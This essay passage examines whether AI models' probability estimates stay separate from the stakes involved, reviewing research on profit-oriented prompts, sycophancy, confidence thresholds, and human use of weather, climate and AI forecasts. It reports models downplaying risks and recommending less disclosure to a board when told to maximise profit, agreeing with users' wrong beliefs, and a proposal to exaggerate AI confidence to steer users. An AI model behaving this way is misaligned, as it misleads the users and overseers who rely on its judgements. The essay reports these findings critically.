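A business's instruction to maximise profit can also change how a model judges risk. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight mostly older models on company documents with ambiguous warning signs, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, while warning against both needless alarms and missed dangers. With that addition, the share of answers that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, and the models rated the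 same risks as less severe. Two models changed their judgements by more than 15 percentage points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't change. Telling some of the models to put safety first had almost no effect.

This is weaker evidence against independence than a change in probability would be, because severity is partly a value judgement. A model could give an accident the same probability and still rate it as less important to a company that cares about profit.

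A user's wishes are harder to study, because what she tells the model may also be evidence. Suppose the chance of frost is 10%, and a grower says she expects frost. If growers say this twice as often before a frost as on other evenings, the probability should rise to about 18%. If she says only that she *hopes* there will be no frost, it should stay at 10%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes the same distinction, and treats agreement with a user as a fault when the model changes its probability more than the user's statement justifies.

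*BASIL* (2025) describes a good way to measure a model's deference to the user. The researchers ask for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a stranger's opinion, then with the same opinion in the user's own voice. If the user has no special knowledge, her opinion should shift the probability as much as the stranger's does, and any extra shift is deference. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), experiments in 2025 had already found that models moved too far towards users' beliefs. In one, when a user simply stated a wrong belief, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

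Asking for advice can also change how a model treats uncertainty. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same statistics in two settings. All four were much less careful to distinguish correlation from causation when the user wanted practical recommendations rather than academic scrutiny. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a probability, worded as either the chance of a gain or the complementary chance of a loss. The wording changed the kind of recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons, though most changes were in how uncertain the advice was. The advice was much more consistent when the probability was first converted to a standard form.

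### Asking for the probability separately

A simple precaution is to ask for the probability without mentioning the stakes and take them into account afterwards. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this with descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They asked each model for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another, then worked out what relative weights on the possible errors would best explain its recommendations.

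Yamin and colleagues started from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, in which the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. The probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, ranked patients by urgency very well. They conclude that much of the problem was that the service implicitly gave heavy weight to avoiding unnecessary hospital visits, though it also missed more emergencies than that weighting could explain. When nobody specified how bad each kind of error was, different models behaved as if a missed emergency was worse than a false alarm by very different amounts.

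Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, even though they ranked patients well. A hospital with enough reviewed cases can still use them by finding the cut-off that works best given the consequences of each kind of error there. But that cut-off is specific to the model and the hospital, so a patient who treated the number as an accurate probability might still choose badly.

Leaving out the consequences doesn't always hide the stakes, either. A question about making a deadly toxin reveals them, and a user who asks about the AI bubble may have told the model about her investments weeks earlier.

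### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Developers can also state the stakes and train the model to use them only in its decision. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for deciding whether to answer a question or reply "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on them should always guess.

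The proposal is to announce a confidence target *t* with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above the target. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of about 67%.) This is the growers' cost threshold again, where *a* = *t*/(1 − *t*) is the loss from answering wrongly and *b* = 1 is the loss from withholding a right answer.

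Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer. It should give the answer in a pub quiz with a target of 50%, but say "I don't know" to a nurse who asks about a dose with a target of 99%. Its probability is the same in both cases, and the person who sets the target makes the value judgement openly. But a reader who sees only "I don't know" can't tell whether the model was 98% sure or 10% sure, so someone with a different target would still need the probability itself.

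*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty builds a single threshold into the model, so earlier researchers had to train a separate model for each penalty. Its own method trains one model to follow whatever target the prompt states.

Some models already respond to stated confidence thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. Without a stated threshold, it answered when its confidence was above about 39%. That cutoff is right if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points for every point a right answer earns, but nobody had openly chosen that penalty.

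The emergency-care experiment tried seven cost ratios, from a missed emergency being a hundredth as bad as a false alarm to a hundred times as bad. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini needed to reason first. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted to the ratios in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. An earlier study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All three struggled to adopt costs the researchers requested, or even to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions.

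A model that leaves values to people should detect when nobody has supplied any. In the experiment with the small models, the researchers replaced one or both error costs in half the prompts with irrelevant details, such as how long the intervention takes. The right response to these prompts was to give a probability, identify what was missing and make no decision. Without special training or time to reason, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the figure was 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five.

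### What carries over to Scientist AI

A search of research preprints found no test results from a LawZero prototype, though LawZero may have reported some elsewhere. None of the models above had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose, so their faults don't show that Scientist AI would have the same ones. The small models' improvement suggests that developers can teach a network to keep its probabilities steadier, but those models improved by copying earlier answers, which is very different from learning to approximate a posterior.

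Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models give probabilities that are consistent with one another, which is one property LawZero's training is meant to produce. The frost forecast at the start combined an 80% chance of cloud, a 20% chance of clear sky and the risk of frost under each to get 10%. A model that gave those same chances and risks but answered 14% when asked directly about frost would be inconsistent. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the others.

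GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own combined answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, so the best models are already close to consistent without LawZero's training. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average discrepancy about as large as the one between 10% and 14%. In every model, larger discrepancies tended to go with larger errors, so an operator could use them as a warning without knowing the right answer. But probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still depend on the stakes, as they did for the designer who dreaded frost and started with a 90% probability of clear sky.

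The experiments are most useful to LawZero as tests to repeat on its own system. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariance is hard to test from behaviour, but the giraffe bet is a partial check. If testers swap the good and bad consequences of an answer, the Predictor's answer should stay the same. A failure would be more informative than a pass, because the testers might not have thought of a consequence that would change the answer.

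They would also have to look at much smaller probabilities. In the emergency-care experiment, the most cautious instruction implied a threshold of about 1%, and Potash counted every probability below 1% as 1%. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.1% would behave differently if the stakes moved an estimate from 0.5% to 0.05%, but Potash's measure would count both as 1%.

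## Do people who receive probabilities supply the values themselves?

Even if a Predictor kept everyone's stakes out of its probabilities, people would still have to judge how bad each possible mistake would be and act accordingly. Weather forecasters and climate scientists have published probabilities for decades, so researchers have been able to study how readers understand them. More recently, researchers have studied people who get probabilities from AI.

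### The democratic argument

Suppose a town can build cheap houses by a river if it accepts a 1% chance of a flood each year. A hydrologist can estimate that chance, but she has no special authority to say whether the houses are worth the risk. In a democracy, that decision belongs to the residents or the people they elect.

*Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) attributes an argument of this kind to the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who defended value-free science because of the place he thought science should have in a democracy. One reason for such a view is trust, since residents can't use the hydrologist's estimate to make up their own minds if they suspect she raised it because she dislikes building near rivers.

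*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) describes a similar division of labour in American government. Scientists estimate how probable and how large a hazard is, and managing the risk is a political task. The experts work under political appointees, who answer to elected officials. But the idea of value-free science also helped supporters of expert government keep decisions out of politics by presenting them as science. A government could misuse an oracle in the same way, by announcing that a risk is only 0.1% as if that settled whether to accept it.

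Even neutral advice might not satisfy everyone. *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (Horizons, 2026) describes research across European democracies which found that citizens value experts' independence, but disapprove of their involvement in policy when it conflicts with the citizens' own interests and values.

### Choosing what to ask and what to publish

The main objection to the democratic argument is that someone must still choose which questions the oracle answers and which answers the public sees. In 1997, for example, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would rise to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. Judging by the errors in its past forecasts, there was about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but the service published only the 49-foot prediction. The river reached 54 feet, and the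 flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes.

This account comes from an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which Curry (2012) quotes at length in *The weatherman is not a moron*. The Weather Service's forecasters later told researchers they had feared that admitting any uncertainty would lose them the public's confidence.

At a 35% risk, raising the levees with sandbags was worthwhile for anyone who thought an avoidable flood was more than about 1.9 times as bad as unnecessary sandbagging. The flood cost billions of dollars, so nearly every resident would probably have agreed. But residents never saw the probability, so they couldn't apply their values to it.

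Letting people ask an oracle their own questions would answer much of this objection. A resident who knew the height of the levees could have asked how likely the river was to rise above 52 feet. She would still have needed to know that this was the right question, and the Scaffold would have had to release the answer.

### When forecasters lean towards rain

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) examines 169,163 rain forecasts collected from The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Forecasts of 40% to 90% made up to a few days ahead were well calibrated. But the most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, and it rained after only 5.5% of those forecasts.

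Suppose someone thinks getting soaked is six times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. It makes sense for her to take one when the chance of rain is above 1/7, or about 14%, so she takes it when she hears 20%. But the real risk was 5.5%, so she should have left it at home.

There are two explanations for this bias. Bickel and Kim suspect the software that the forecasters used to edit the computer's predictions. The forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and the software adjusted the probability to match. It seems to have treated all probabilities low enough for a "dry" forecast as nearly equivalent.

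The other explanation is that the broadcaster was avoiding complaints. People rarely mind an unexpectedly dry day, but they blame the forecaster if rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecasts had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble". Both explanations may be right, since a company that benefits from predicting too much rain has little reason to correct software that does so.

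*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined 12.8 million forecasts and found that the National Weather Service's official forecasts generally outperformed The Weather Channel's. Most of the Service's probabilities failed a strict calibration test, but with so many forecasts even small errors are enough to fail. Calibration errors lowered its overall score only slightly.

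Both organisations also left out some numbers. The Weather Service's website usually didn't show chances of rain below 20%, so someone who would act on a 10% chance couldn't tell whether to. The Weather Channel avoided 50% because it believed people would think it meant the forecasters didn't know. But a 50% forecast would have been informative, since rain fell in only about 22% of the forecast periods.

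### How readers understand "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports many of its probabilities in words with fixed numerical meanings. Steele's argument about coarse scales concerned the adviser who has to choose the word, but the reader can misinterpret it.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences adapted from an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant. Some volunteers could look up the official meanings at any time. The table shows how many gave a range that lay entirely within the official one:

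| Phrase | Official meaning | Correct range without the definitions | Correct range with the definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, but the volunteers' best guesses were also often wrong, and were too close to 50%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) describes the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Readers whose guesses are too close to 50% will take too many precautions against dangers that are "very unlikely" and too few against dangers that are "very likely".

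Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", raised the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's from 27% to 40% in the international study, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. A separate list of definitions is less useful because readers often ignore it, as Wintle, Fraser and Wills note in *Verbal Probabilities*. Budescu also recommends changing the official meanings to fit how people already use the words.

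Two phrases can also convey roughly the same probability but lead to different decisions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility". In one experiment, readers took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "a small possibility" to mean about 19%. But when asked to complete the statement with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Readers were also more likely to think that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues.

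In an earlier role-playing experiment, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020, *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*) found that people took necessary precautions more often when they read the positive phrases. But in one of the 2025 experiments, the wording made no difference to how worried people were.

An oracle that gives numbers avoids much of the confusion about meaning, but numbers also direct readers' attention. In the 2025 experiments, a probability of "10–33%" made people think about the event happening, much as "a small probability" did. *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (University of Essex, 2025) reports Juanchich's worry that calling a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise "unlikely" may make people less willing to prepare for it. That is a good reason to avoid the word, but choosing a phrase *because* it encourages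 precautions means deciding for readers that too little caution is worse than too much. An oracle could instead state both the 20% chance that the event will happen and the 80% chance that it won't.

### What people do with an AI's probabilities

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether people follow an AI's probabilities more closely when those probabilities are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 online workers imagined planning an outdoor activity. Each saw 20 rain forecasts from a neural network and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel. In the other, 175 workers played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the network's probability of repayment and could change their rating. In both experiments, participants learned the outcome after each case.

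Calibrating the network reduced the average gap between its probabilities and what happened from about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans to less than one for both. This made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts or how much they said they trusted them.

Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers changed the calibrated numbers. They relied on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so the researchers made the numbers more extreme to compensate. Their formula would have the network report a 10% chance of rain as about 4.5%, because the average person is supposed to react to 4.5% as if it were 10%.

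This would be a bad policy for an oracle, because it misleads anyone who takes the numbers at face value. Suppose the probability of frost is 10%, but the oracle tells the lettuce grower it is 4.5%. His threshold for covering his beds is 5%, so he leaves them bare, which costs him an average of 50 euros more than covering them. A guardrail that used the altered number would make the same kind of mistake.

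Developers may still find such changes tempting. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI exaggerated its confidence. An oracle that did this would give up honesty to influence its users, even if the influence helped them.

The experiments with rain and loans don't show whether people applied their own values. The researchers measured the correlation between the forecasts and the ratings, which is highest when someone's inclination to cancel rises steadily with the chance of rain. A person with a firm threshold of 10% would give a 1 to every forecast below 10% and a 5 to every forecast above it. If the forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, her correlation would be only about 0.52, even though she was following decision theory exactly. A better test would be to vary how bad each kind of mistake would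 be and see whether people change their thresholds, as Yamin and colleagues did with language models.

One result suggests that people don't simply defer to the machine. Another group also saw altered probabilities, but the outcomes reported to them were random. Their decisions followed the forecasts significantly less, so they seem to have noticed within 20 cases that the forecasts were useless. This fits an earlier study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than the confidence it gave with each answer.

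However, the participants had little to lose. A loan officer in the experiment gained or lost at most ten cents per decision. A doctor or judge faces much more serious consequences and may also worry about having to explain why she ignored the machine.

### When there are too many decisions

People can't weigh every risk themselves if there are too many. Suppose an oracle receives ten million questions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to decide whether the risk of releasing each answer is acceptable. Checking them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day. The Guardrail therefore needs a threshold in its code.

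Developers could ask people to review only the doubtful cases, but they need a rule for what counts as doubtful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses systems that intervene when a model's prediction is too uncertain, for instance by warning the decision-maker. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest, at 1, when the probability is 50%, and falls to zero at 0 and 100%. If the entropy cut-off is 0.5, the system flags probabilities between about 11% and 89%.

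A 10% chance of poisoning would therefore pass without a warning. The rule treats 10% and 90% as equally certain, which is reasonable only if a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad. The article says developers should choose the cut-off carefully for each use, but treats how to do so as outside its scope.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) studies people solving visual puzzles with help from an AI, which gives a probability for each of eight possible answers. As a theoretical comparison, it calculates what would happen under another rule, where the AI's first choice replaces the person's answer whenever it is more than ten percentage points ahead of the second.

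Under this rule, the AI could overrule someone with an answer it gave a probability of only 22%, if no other answer had more than 11.5%. But if it gave two answers 54% and 46%, the person would still decide. Researchers can test such a rule on puzzles by counting correct answers. That wouldn't be enough for a rule about medicines, where some wrong answers are far worse than others.

Time pressure could have a similar effect even when a person makes the final decision. Someone with ten seconds per case will probably use a fixed cut-off too, and the easiest one is whatever the software suggests.

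Developers could avoid imposing one threshold on everyone by asking users in advance how bad each mistake would be. The software would give the growers with seedlings and cabbages the same forecast but advise each according to their own threshold. It could do this for thousands of decisions without changing any probabilities. But many people know less precisely than the growers how bad each mistake would be. If they accepted default settings instead, the software would apply the developers' values to their decisions.
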